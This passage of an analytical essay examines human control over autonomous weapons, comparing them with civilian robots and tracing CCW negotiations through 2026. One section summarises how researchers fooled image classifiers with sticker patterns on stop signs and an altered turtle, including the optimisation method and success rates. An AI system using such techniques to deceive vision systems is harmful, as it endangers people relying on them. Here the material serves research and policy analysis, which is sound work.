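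The people who do know often have reasons to mislead. A manufacturer may exaggerate what its software can do to attract buyers, and a government may deny using autonomy that would bring it legal or diplomatic trouble. Each side in a war gains from accusing the other of letting machines kill. A statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a minister admits to tests that critics would condemn. Fedorov, however, was also promoting Ukraine's technology.

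Published videos mostly show drones that hit something. No public record shows how many drones lost their target, switched to the wrong one or struck a civilian after the link failed. Without the number of flights and errors, nobody outside the two armies can calculate whether bystanders are in more danger when software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres or when a pilot does so with a failing video feed.

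## Whether civilian experience carries over to weapons

Civilian robots have left a much fuller public record than weapons have, so it is tempting to let that record decide how much control weapons need. The ICRC drew on it cautiously in 2019. Its report does not number its steps, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Civilian robots that could kill or injure people must meet strict requirements. People must be able to supervise them, intervene and switch them off, or a fail-safe must take over. The robots must also be predictable and reliable, and work within operating limits.
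2. Autonomous weapons are unpredictable for the same reasons as civilian robots. Their surroundings trigger their actions, and their tasks and software can be complex.
3. Weapons also face an opponent who will try to deceive them.
4. Standards for human control over weapons should therefore be "at least as stringent" as civilian ones.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a weapon's mistake matters at least as much as a car's. Few people would deny this, but the meaning of "stringent" is less clear.

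### What "at least as stringent" asks for

A standard can be strict about results or about human involvement. In 2019 the two usually went together, because regulators who worried about self-driving cars generally required a driver who could take over. Regulators have since accepted driverless taxis whose remote staff mostly give advice. The civilian comparison therefore no longer supports requiring live supervision in every case, only where it has not been replaced by operating limits, a working fail-safe and a great deal of evidence.

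The ICRC goes further and calls supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements". These requirements are stricter than civilian practice in 2026, so the argument for them has to rest on how weapons differ from civilian systems.

Civilian rules are an uneven model for weapons. The ICRC observes that they often come after the technology they govern, and that each tends to cover one application. Company principles are less stable. Google's 2018 principles, which the ICRC cited, ruled out work on weapons, but Google dropped that commitment in 2025.

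The reasoning behind a civilian standard may carry over better than its contents. One ISO standard for road vehicles grades components by how severe the harm from a failure would be, how likely that harm is, and how well the user could avoid it. A loitering munition over a town would belong in the most demanding grade, because a wrong attack would probably kill someone, bystanders would usually be present, and they could do little to escape. Over open sea, harm would be less likely because there are fewer people to hit. The method therefore supports strict control in towns and allows looser control at sea.

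### Where weapons and civilian robots are alike

Civilian robots and autonomous weapons have most in common when both rely on machine vision. The ICRC gives the example of software that has learned to recognise cats from pictures of cats on chairs. It may miss a cat on the floor, or label an empty chair a cat, because it has learned which patterns occur together and has no concept of a cat. Similarly, software trained on pictures of tanks on dirt tracks could miss a tank on a road or mistake a tractor on a track for a tank. Self-driving taxi companies can reduce such errors by collecting more pictures of the streets they serve, but an army may have few pictures of the next place it fights.

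Many existing weapons react to an object's speed and path or to a radar signal, without using machine vision. Their surroundings can also be simpler than a street, and a shell approaching over empty sea is easier to recognise than a cyclist at dusk. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) cites a campaign group's description of weapons that "sense and react to military objects". These weapons repeat a small set of actions from a fixed base or a ship, in places with few civilians, while people watch them constantly.

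A fenced factory robot is a better comparison for such weapons than a driverless taxi, but only if civilians are kept out of the area. USS Vincennes was at sea, but under a civilian air route, when its crew shot down Iran Air 655.

### How to deceive machine vision

The ICRC's best-known example of deception is an altered stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tried to make software read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit by adding only black and white stickers. Fooling software with a real sign is harder than with a digital picture, because a passing camera sees the sign from many distances and angles and may not register very small changes.

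The researchers photographed signs under varied conditions and generated further variations by computer. A program then searched for the pattern that made this sum as small as possible:

size of the alteration + colours a printer cannot reproduce + average distance from the false answer across all the images

The researchers first let the pattern cover the whole sign to find the areas where the software was most sensitive. They then confined the pattern to patches in those areas and shaped the patches like graffiti, which people tend to ignore. The software gave the false answer in every image from the stationary tests and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a car driving towards the sign.

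The ICRC overstates this by describing it as tricking the image recognition used in self-driving cars. Eykholt and colleagues built the software themselves, knew exactly how it worked, and gave it images already cropped to the sign. A car's software must first detect the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was a reply to their work, though Eykholt and colleagues say they have since extended their method to one such detector.

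Commercial systems proved harder to attack than the early experiments implied. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that some published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain products, but that success rates overall were much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many products store the location of a sign once they have detected it. Suppose stickers make the software misread a stop sign in 84.8 per cent of frames, independently each time. The chance of it misreading the sign in ten frames running is 0.848¹⁰, or about 19 per cent, so a car that stores any stop sign it recognises once would usually stop. The real protection is weaker, because consecutive frames are similar and the errors are therefore not independent.

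An enemy has more reason than a vandal to attempt such tricks, and may have better means. Investigators in Ukraine recovered a Molniya drone's code from wreckage, and anyone who does the same with another weapon starts with the knowledge that Eykholt and colleagues had.

However, deceiving a weapon does not always endanger civilians. Armies mostly want to hide their vehicles or draw fire onto decoys, and a weapon that overlooks a hidden tank mainly hurts the side using it. Civilians are in danger when software mistakes something protected for a target. *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) mentions a 3D-printed turtle that researchers altered until software classified it as a rifle. An army has little reason to make its own schools look like tanks, but it may put a decoy next to a school or make its lorries look civilian. The attacker may then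 respond by widening the range of things the weapon can hit. The presence of an opponent is therefore a very good reason to doubt a weapon's reliability, but a less direct reason to expect civilian deaths.

As the ICRC suggests, a person who checks the target on live video gives some protection against altered images, as long as jamming has not cut the link. For example, stickers on a stop sign would not fool a driver, although the ICRC notes that some altered images may fool people too.

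### Ground nobody can fence and tests nobody can run

Much of the safety of civilian robots comes from operators choosing and preparing the setting. Troops can do something similar around a ship or a base, but not on ground the enemy holds. A map of a contested town goes out of date whenever the town is shelled, and residents may have to move at any hour.

Weapons also fire too rarely to build up a record like that of taxis. By the same reasoning as for cars, testers would need about 3,000 attacks without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a thousand goes wrong. US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war. Exercises add cases, but they include only the deceptions that the testers thought of.

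*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a 2013 US military planning document that found test ranges adequate only for systems with "very limited autonomous capabilities". A later study for the Defense Department judged existing methods inadequate for software that learns and adapts. Cheap drones may ease the shortage of test data, since an army that launches thousands of them a month gathers data quickly. But the data shows how the enemy operated when it was collected, which may since have changed, and often does not reveal who was near the explosion.

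People at risk from weapons also tend to have less say over that risk than people at risk from civilian robots. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) suggests that patients may need to know about a surgeon's power to override a robot before they consent to an operation. Passengers in a self-driving taxi also choose to get in, but pedestrians have not agreed to the risk it poses, so consent does not neatly separate civilian machines from weapons. Pedestrians can, however, sue the taxi company and vote against the politicians who let it operate. A villager beneath a foreign loitering munition can do neither, which is a good reason to demand more evidence before anyone launches it.

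### When harm is the purpose

The civilian comparison is also less useful because a weapon is meant to destroy things, so it cannot be "safe" in the way a lift is. Civilian standards exist to avoid harm. For weapons, the ICRC says standards should instead ensure that people can use them with minimal risk of indiscriminate effects and other unintended consequences.

This makes performance much harder to measure. An injury on the road counts against a taxi's safety record whatever the passengers were doing, but a burnt-out lorry may be the result of a lawful attack or a crime, depending on who was inside, what the commander knew and the military value of the attack. The weapon's records may contain none of this information, and investigators may be unable to reach the site. An army would have to decide which deaths to count before it could publish a figure like injury crashes per million miles.

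Delay is also more dangerous in war. A taxi passenger arrives late if the car waits for advice, but a ship's crew may die while waiting to identify a missile. A defensive weapon may protect civilians, as when it shoots down rockets aimed at a city. Requiring another human approval in such a case shifts risk from one group to another and may increase the total. An attacker often has time to wait, however, so this does not justify every fast weapon.

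### Holding fire as a fail-safe

In one respect, weapons ought to be easier to make safe than cars. A car that stops on a motorway creates a new hazard, while a weapon can often simply not fire. But this depends on the weapon and the moment:

| Situation | Least dangerous response | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry gun loses its link | Hold fire | An intruder gets past |
| Loitering munition loses its link before finding a target | Go to an empty area, then land or destroy itself | Wreckage or explosives reach people below |
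| Missile is already diving when a bus appears | Turn aside, if there is time | It explodes somewhere else |
| Ship's defences cannot identify a fast object coming closer | No clearly safe response | Firing may destroy an aircraft, and waiting may lose the ship |

The law also favours restraint in attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A designer could apply the same principle by making the weapon hold its fire unless its sensor readings agree.

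Holding fire works as a safeguard only if something triggers it. A weapon can detect that it has lost its link or left its permitted area. It is much less likely to detect that someone has deceived it, because successful deception produces output that looks normal. The software that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, for example, detected no fault.

Opponents can also exploit the fail-safe. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. An enemy who learns that a weapon holds its fire when it loses contact will jam its communications. The army that owns the weapon will then want to remove the safeguard, whereas a taxi company facing a few protesters has little reason to do so.

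Because automatic fail-safes have these gaps, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in their 2020 review that a person should act as a fail-safe, helping to prevent a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or excessive incidental harm. They consider limits set before launch insufficient for a munition that searches an area for hours, because civilians may enter it in that time and someone must be able to react.

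They make an exception for purely defensive weapons that attack objects, such as those that shoot down missiles. They would accept a supervisor with only a veto over these weapons, because requiring a human decision on every target could endanger the people being defended. For systems that protect vehicles, they would rule out this looser supervision where many civilians are present.

The exception is reasonable, but it should not count as proof that a veto works. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, human control over air defences has in some situations become "effectively meaningless", which sets a problematic precedent for other weapons. Armies may need a defence that acts too fast for people to control, and they can say so without describing the operator's role as control.

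### The case that human control costs lives

Others draw the opposite lesson from civilian automation. Driverless taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do on comparable streets. Ficuciello and colleagues recount that in tests on pigs, a robot called STAR stitched intestines better than expert surgeons by several measures. Those who draw this lesson argue that if machines can also identify targets more accurately than people, requiring a person to make the decision will lead to some civilian deaths that a machine would have avoided.

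The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made this argument about weapons since the 2000s. He argues that soldiers break the law of war partly out of fear, anger and the wish to survive, which robots don't have. A robot does not need to protect itself, so its designers can make it wait where a frightened soldier would shoot. Several governments, including the United States and Israel, have also said that autonomy can improve compliance with the law. A US delegation quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh added that an operator who reflexively approves every strike exercises little judgement, and that people can exercise judgement through automation.

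If soldiers wrongly attacked civilians in 5 of every 100 doubtful encounters and a machine did so in 2, insisting on soldiers would cause three more wrong attacks per hundred encounters. The victims would be no better off because a person had made the decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) raise the possibility of a moral and even legal duty to replace human operators wherever machines protect people better. Defenders of human control have to take that possibility seriously.

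But the machine's average depends on the mixture of situations it meets. Suppose it makes 1 mistake per 1,000 ordinary encounters but fails in half of those where an opponent has set out to deceive it. A person makes 10 mistakes per 1,000 ordinary encounters and fails in a tenth of the deceptive ones. The figures are invented, but they show how the ranking can reverse:

| Share of encounters that are deceptive | Machine's mistakes per 1,000 | Person's mistakes per 1,000 |
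|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| 1 per cent | 6 | 11 |
| 10 per cent | 51 | 19 |

The machine is better until deceptive encounters make up about 2.2 per cent of the total. Few people try to deceive a car on the road, and a company can withdraw its fleet if that changes. In war, the opponent influences the share of deceptive encounters and will increase it after discovering which deceptions work. A low accident rate on mapped streets is therefore weak evidence of how a weapon would perform against such an opponent, even if its software is just as good.

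This reply does not show that people are better. Opponents deceive soldiers too, and a tired or frightened soldier may do far worse than assumed in the table. Arkin acknowledged in 2009 that "daunting problems" stood in the way of a robot that obeyed the law, but software has improved greatly since then. To settle the question for a particular weapon, an army would have to test soldiers and software against the same opponent, who must be free to invent new tricks against both.

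Sometimes an attack can require the agreement of both a person and a machine. If the soldier errs in 5 per cent of cases and the machine in 2 per cent, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.1 per cent. Automation bias makes the errors less independent, and the pair will also miss more real targets. Even so, requiring both uses the machine's accuracy while keeping the person's judgement. The argument against human control is strongest where there is no time to get both agreements, chiefly in defence against missiles.

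Amoroso and Tamburrini also object that counting casualties battle by battle is too narrow. Autonomous weapons could spread to terrorists and repressive governments, set off an arms race, or make leaders more willing to start wars because fewer of their soldiers would die. If such weapons halved civilian deaths per battle but tripled the number of battles, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Forecasts of these effects are far less certain than crash statistics, and civilian robotics offers almost no help with them because safer taxis in one city don't threaten its neighbours.

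Some people would object to a machine deciding to kill even if it never made a mistake, because they think this violates human dignity. Civilian accident rates can neither support nor refute this view. The 2018 post on the ICRC's blog that described software as a means of human control suggests that, if such objections are persuasive, states could require a minimum of human involvement as a separate rule instead of presenting it as a question of control. A separate rule would make the disagreement clearer, since better software could satisfy a demand for control but not a demand that a person decide.

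### How US policy treats vehicles and weapons

In *Regulation & Governance*, Firlej and Taeihagh compare US policies on weapons and vehicles from 2012 to 2018. They distinguish control that people exert while a machine operates, including supervision and remote control, from control by design, which comes from testing the machine and building in its behaviour.

A 2012 Defense Department directive required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that could not complete an attack within the time they intended had to stop or request further instructions. The Transportation Department's 2018 guidance, by contrast, said that federal vehicle rules would "no longer assume" a human driver. Among the states, Illinois and Connecticut required a driver ready to take over, Florida did not, and California accepted a remote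 operator. Firlej and Taeihagh consider California's combination of design requirements and human backup similar to the policy on weapons.

They conclude that the states mainly wanted safe vehicles and regarded the driver as a temporary precaution. The weapons directive treated human judgement as something to preserve. The difference makes sense because once a car can drive safely, there may be nothing left for a driver to decide, while choosing whom to attack remains a moral and legal decision however accurate the weapon is.

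On paper, the United States asked for more human control over weapons than over cars, as the ICRC would wish. But the directive allowed officials to waive most of its requirements in cases of "urgent military operational need". According to Firlej and Taeihagh, a waiver could remove both the testing and the operator's ability to step in, leaving only a legal review. The directive did not define "urgent" or give operators specific guidance on when to override a weapon. A taxi company cannot skip its tests on grounds of urgent need. Because war creates such urgency, the military standard may be weaker than the civilian one when troops most want the weapon.

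The study covers only published documents, so it leaves out secret military rules and what soldiers and drivers did. Both military and civilian rules have also changed. The Defense Department revised its directive in 2023, and California now makes robotaxi companies get permission in stages. Comparing a rule with its exceptions is still a useful test of any policy described as strict.

### From weapons to the operating theatre

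Researchers have also applied ideas from the weapons debate to civilian robots. The philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, who writes on autonomous weapons with the lawyer Daniele Amoroso, has worked with Fanny Ficuciello, other engineers and a surgeon to apply "meaningful human control" to surgical robots. They argue that the control a surgeon needs depends on what the robot does, where in the body it works and how it decides. This is close to the ICRC's claim about task and environment, though the group reached it through surgical practice and medical ethics.

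Robots with the same level of autonomy can need different supervision. With both STAR, which sews tissue, and ROBODOC, which mills bone for hip replacements, a surgeon assigns the task and watches the robot carry it out. But ROBODOC can follow its plan closely, while STAR must adjust as the tissue moves. STAR's supervisor therefore has to check more often and judge whether the robot's adjustments are sensible.

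Some robots instead correct the surgeon, resisting when an instrument approaches a forbidden region even if the surgeon means to go there. To keep meaningful control, the surgeon then needs a way to overrule the correction, and enough time and information to decide whether to use it. The surgeon must watch the robot more closely if it learned the boundaries from data than if a person drew them.

Ficuciello and colleagues also find that human control can conflict with the patient's good, a problem with a close parallel in missile defence. Robots could let less experienced surgeons join tiny blood vessels, which few specialists can do by hand. But a surgeon who could not do the work may be unable to tell when the robot is doing it badly. In an emergency such as severe bleeding from a burst aneurysm, a robot might stabilise the patient before any surgeon could approve its plan. Ficuciello and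 colleagues therefore consider letting a robot perform a few narrow emergency tasks without approval or veto. *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024) returns to this conflict.

The parallel with weapons is limited because the emergency robot puts at risk the same person it is trying to help, who would probably die without it. A missile defence protects the people behind it, but if it makes a mistake, it may kill people in an aircraft that was no danger to anyone.

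## Rules proposed and agreed for weapons

Most people who propose rules for autonomous weapons accept that human control should depend partly on circumstances, but they disagree about which requirements must be the same everywhere. Their proposals can be compared by applying them to a drone that an army sends to search 100 square kilometres for an hour and dive at the first military vehicle its software recognises. On one flight it looks for missile boats on the open sea, and on another for armoured vehicles beside a town. An operator can watch through its camera and call off the attack as long as the radio link holds.

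Suppose the software mistakes one civilian boat or vehicle in a thousand for a target, and the drone passes two an hour at sea but 200 an hour near the town. If it meets no real targets, the exposure model predicts 0.002 mistakes per one-hour flight at sea and 0.2 near the town. Because the drone can attack only once, it would hit a civilian boat or vehicle on about one flight in 500 at sea and more than one in six near the town. The commander could make the flight near the town as safe as the one at sea by cutting it to 36 seconds.

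### A person who thinks about each target

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, reduced the older scales of automation to five levels for weapons:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists possible targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it.
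4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without involving anyone.

Sharkey accepts only the first level without reservation. At this level, the person must know the situation around the target at the time of the attack, have time to consider whether the attack is necessary and who else it might harm, and be able to call off the attack quickly. Sharkey accepts the second level if the person really deliberates about the targets on the list. He rejects the third because of automation bias, and the fourth because a short veto period leaves the person no time to doubt.

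Under this rule, the person has the same job at sea as near a town, whether the target is a slow lorry or a fast missile. That makes the rule clear, but applied strictly it would forbid most of the defences that now protect warships. It also doesn't account for how much time the operator has to examine a suggested target.

Amoroso and Tamburrini kept Sharkey's levels of human control but let the required level change. The purpose of control stays fixed. There must be a person as a fail-safe, someone must be answerable for the result, and a human being must take the decisions that affect people's lives. By default, a weapon needs the higher levels of control, but states may agree on exceptions for particular missions and places, such as missile defence.

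With a strict rule as the default, states that want looser control for a type of weapon would have to persuade the others, and the strict rule would apply until states agreed otherwise. Without such a default, a state can keep its freedom to use the weapon by objecting to every proposed limit. But states would first have to adopt the default, and those with the most to lose from it could refuse.

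### Limits that do part of the person's work

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, in their 2020 study for SIPRI and the ICRC, relied less on the moment of attack. They combined three kinds of control:

- **Limits on the weapon**, such as its permitted targets, its area, its running time and its fail-safes.
- **Limits on the environment**, such as barriers, warnings and zones that civilians may not enter.
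- **Human supervision**, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off.

Commanders may change the combination of controls, provided they can still meet their legal duties. At sea, a navy can warn ships to stay away and then rely more on limits. Near a town, residents may have nowhere to go, so the commander needs a smaller area, a shorter flight and closer supervision. This is the most practical form of the ICRC's claim about task, environment and timescale. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum for each control, so a commander who badly wants to use a weapon can call almost any combination sufficient.

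In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale, and allow them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. People would also have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offers treaty language for some of this. Its ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender. It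 also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

The ICRC would limit attacks on objects to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops, but it may be an ordinary bus again by the time a drone finds it. A tank's status does not change in this way. The restriction therefore removes one of the judgements that software handles worst, while leaving the weapon useful against an opponent's main equipment.

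Targeting objects is hard to separate from targeting people. A drone that attacks tanks also kills their crews, and it cannot tell whether they are trying to surrender. Restricting the drone to tanks also does not protect a family walking beside one. This is why the ICRC also wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians.

### Certified designs and approved judgement

Cummings, whose research on automation bias appears earlier, argued in 2019 that "meaningful human certification" would protect people better than meaningful human control, because operators kept in the loop still make mistakes. Under this proposal, the makers of an autonomous weapon would have to prove by rigorous testing, before anyone used it, that it performs at least as well as people would. Live human control could then be reduced as far as the evidence allowed, without lowering the required performance.

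Certifiers would have to specify the conditions each certificate covers. An army can learn very little from tests on missile boats in calm water about how a drone would perform against armoured vehicles beside a town, so the second flight would need its own certificate. Certifiers would also need to retest the drone whenever its software changed or an enemy found a new way to deceive it. The proposal's strength is that people would exercise judgement when they have time to do so, and its main difficulty is the shortage of realistic tests.

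The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 also gives much weight to design. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define what is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for the international talks, the US government wrote that there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every situation, and that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It added that human judgment need not mean manual control, and can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

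The United States thus starts from nearly the same premise as the ICRC but concludes that its own officials should decide what the circumstances require. The ICRC wants all states to accept a minimum.

The directive mainly sets procedure. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. Supervised defences that protect bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects are exempt. The January 2023 revision requires a weapon to keep its attacks within the area, as well as the time, that its commander and operator intend. It still allows the review to be waived in urgent cases.

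### The six rules applied to the drone

| Rule | At sea | Near the town |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey's levels | A person studies each boat before the drone attacks it | The same, with more bystanders to consider |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini's default | A person chooses the target, unless states agree on an exception for open sea | A person chooses the target |
| SIPRI and ICRC study, 2020 | Limits, a warning to shipping and a supervisor may be enough | Much tighter limits and close supervision, or no flight |
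| ICRC's present position | Allowed against warships if civilians are absent and a supervisor can stop it | Forbidden in autonomous mode while civilians are present |
| Cummings's certification | Allowed if the drone has passed tests at sea | Allowed only if it has passed tests among civilian traffic |
| US directive | Officials approve the design, and the commander judges what control is appropriate | The same procedure, though the commander may decide that more control is appropriate |

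Sharkey's rule is the strictest at sea, because it requires a person's attention even where there is almost nobody to harm. Near the town, the ICRC's position is at least as strict. It would not stop an operator from steering the drone to a tank by live video, since the drone would then no longer be an autonomous weapon. The other rules could all permit some attack there, but they variously rely on the operator, the commander, the tester or the senior official.

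The rules differ most when jamming cuts the link halfway through the flight. Under Sharkey's rule the drone must abandon its search, while under Cummings's it may continue if it has passed tests without a link. Under the US directive, a semi-autonomous drone, whose operator picks the targets, may not choose new ones after losing contact. An autonomous drone that officials have approved may carry on within the commander's intended time, area and other limits.

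### The December 2025 draft

States have debated rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts were to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

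Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft that he revised after each round. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Paragraph III.7 listed five measures by which states should ensure it:

- **A:** a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
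- **B:** effects that users can adequately anticipate and control, including by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks;
- **C:** no significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon itself without human intervention;
- **D:** timely deactivation by a person, a built-in way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself, or both;
- **E:** a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects.

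This comes closest to the combined controls of the 2020 study. The kinds of limit stay the same, but their size varies. Measure D did not require live supervision, so a drone with no antenna could comply by destroying itself after an hour. That might be enough for the flight at sea. Near the town, a timer would not protect a bus that arrived after ten minutes, so the commander would have to rely on B and E.

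The word "context-appropriate" left open how much control is needed and when. During 2025 the chair had asked delegations which factors should determine "the necessary amount and timing" of control, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. He had also asked whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. The December draft did not list the factors, and it introduced the five measures with "should", which is weaker than "must".

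### What the final text lost

The experts adopted their report by consensus at the end of their last session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and finished in the early hours of the next day. The fullest account of the late changes is 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in which a South Korean weekly compares a draft from June with the final report. Together with statements by delegations and campaigners, it shows what happened to the December measures:

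| December measure | Reported change by September |
|---|---|
| A: chain of command, legal assessment and ethics | Reference to ethics removed |
| B: limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | Limit on the number of attacks removed |
| C: no significant change to mission parameters without a person | Accounts conflict |
| D: deactivation or self-destruction | No deletion reported |
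| E: defined perimeter and military objects only | Restriction to military objects removed before the final session |

The accounts conflict over measure C. 한겨레21 lists the clause on mission parameters among the deletions, but a United Nations transcript from a few hours before the adoption records Türkiye's interpretation of a paragraph 36(d) on the same subject. Türkiye understood it to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised. Some version of the clause may therefore have survived.

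Removing the limit on the number of attacks matters for a drone that carries several missiles, but makes little difference for one that can attack only once. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a computer-generated transcript, shows that the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for the limit to be restored. The ICRC argued that a numerical limit gives users concrete guidance about scale.

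The final text also omitted a prohibition from outside paragraph III.7. The December and June drafts had banned using these weapons where users could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. According to 한겨레21, Israel wanted to keep only the word "limit". It argued that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable assessment from the information they have, not to foresee everything a weapon will do. The United States considered the clause redundant because another one already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and simply reflected existing law.

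Israel has a point about wording, since Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks by means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires, and does so without the word "anticipate". But a commander cannot judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive without anticipating it. The deletion does not make the flight near the town lawful, but it removes the most direct explanation a commander would have had of why the flight might be unlawful.

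The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" disappeared too. They were not in the December draft, but the chair had added them by June. Russia, India and Israel objected that some of the terms were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham responded with definitions, describing traceability, for instance, as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions so that people could reconstruct them. Türkiye said nobody could expect absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan answered that it wanted weapons to be predictable, but not absolutely so.

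Explainability was the first of the four terms to be removed. A United Nations transcript shows that on the day before the adoption, Chile regretted its removal but said the other three were still in the revised draft. By the next night, those three had been removed too. Traceability would have been particularly useful after an attack like the one in Zaporizhzhia, where investigators had to work out from wreckage what the software had selected.

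Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. It lists other removals, including references to the design and development of weapons. Earlier drafts had also included a provision against states making or acquiring weapons that they could not use lawfully. Without these passages, the text concentrates on how armies use weapons they already have, although many of the decisions that determine how much control is possible are made much earlier.

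Even so, states as far apart as Russia and Austria agreed on a common description of these weapons and a requirement for human involvement. The description covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a person operating it. The lawyer Aurel Sari warns in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this may include any sensor that can pass data to a weapon, so the parts of an "autonomous weapon" could change from one attack to the next.

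The description may also have a gap for weapons sent after a specific group of targets. In the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous if users give it a class of targets and it chooses among them. The chair distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves. A drone sent to find any armoured vehicle would fall under the rules. One sent after the column that left a certain base that morning might not, even though its software would still have to find the column and could pick the wrong one.

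### How far context may go

The final text replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Delegations argued over the new order because it can leave "control" without the word "human" in front. Pakistan had distinguished the two terms in 2025, as 한겨레21 summarises. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether feasible precautions remain. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing the attack.

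Israel supported the new word order because the old phrase could imply continuous human control while the weapon operates. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs, along with design and governance. Portugal insisted that control must be human. Each position has some basis, because a timer that disables a drone does limit it but cannot detect a bus in the area.

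Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. That is a good reason to exempt such systems, but not to drop the requirement for a drone that searches for an hour. The talks tried to cover both cases with a single paragraph. Amoroso and Tamburrini's system of a default with exceptions would have let states keep the requirement for the drone and relax it for air defence.

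Türkiye made a broader reservation just before the adoption. It said that the text created no new legal standards, and that states should not read it as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The ICRC had taken a similar position on the second point at the same session, saying that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a particular attack.

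They disagree about the measures that would achieve this. In the United Nations transcript, the ICRC described the measures then in the draft as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though their details may vary. Canada thought the measures themselves should depend on context, and did not regard them as obligations that all apply together. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" could turn essential safeguards into options. Russia would leave the most to states. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting, it accepted that human control is important but said that states should decide its forms and methods.

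These readings might lead to the same flight at sea, but they would not near the town. The ICRC's would require that the commander at least be able to limit the targets, area and duration. Canada's would let the commander leave out a measure if the circumstances did not call for it. Russia's would let the commander's government decide what counts as control, leaving other states no agreed standard for objecting.

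A common minimum would still let armies set very different limits, because, as the ICRC itself noted, the measures contain no thresholds. One army could set a limit of five minutes and one square kilometre, and another nine hours and a thousand square kilometres, and both would have limited duration and area. The duty would still have some value, because a commander would have to choose the limits before launch, and investigators could later ask what they were and why they were chosen.

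### Two more years

After the September report, the dispute moved to whether the agreed elements should become a treaty. The number of states ready to negotiate had grown from 42 in a joint statement of September 2025 to 76 a year later. Human Rights Watch notes that 70 of the 76 were parties to the convention, more than half of its 128 members. By November, the Stop Killer Robots coalition, using a looser test, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

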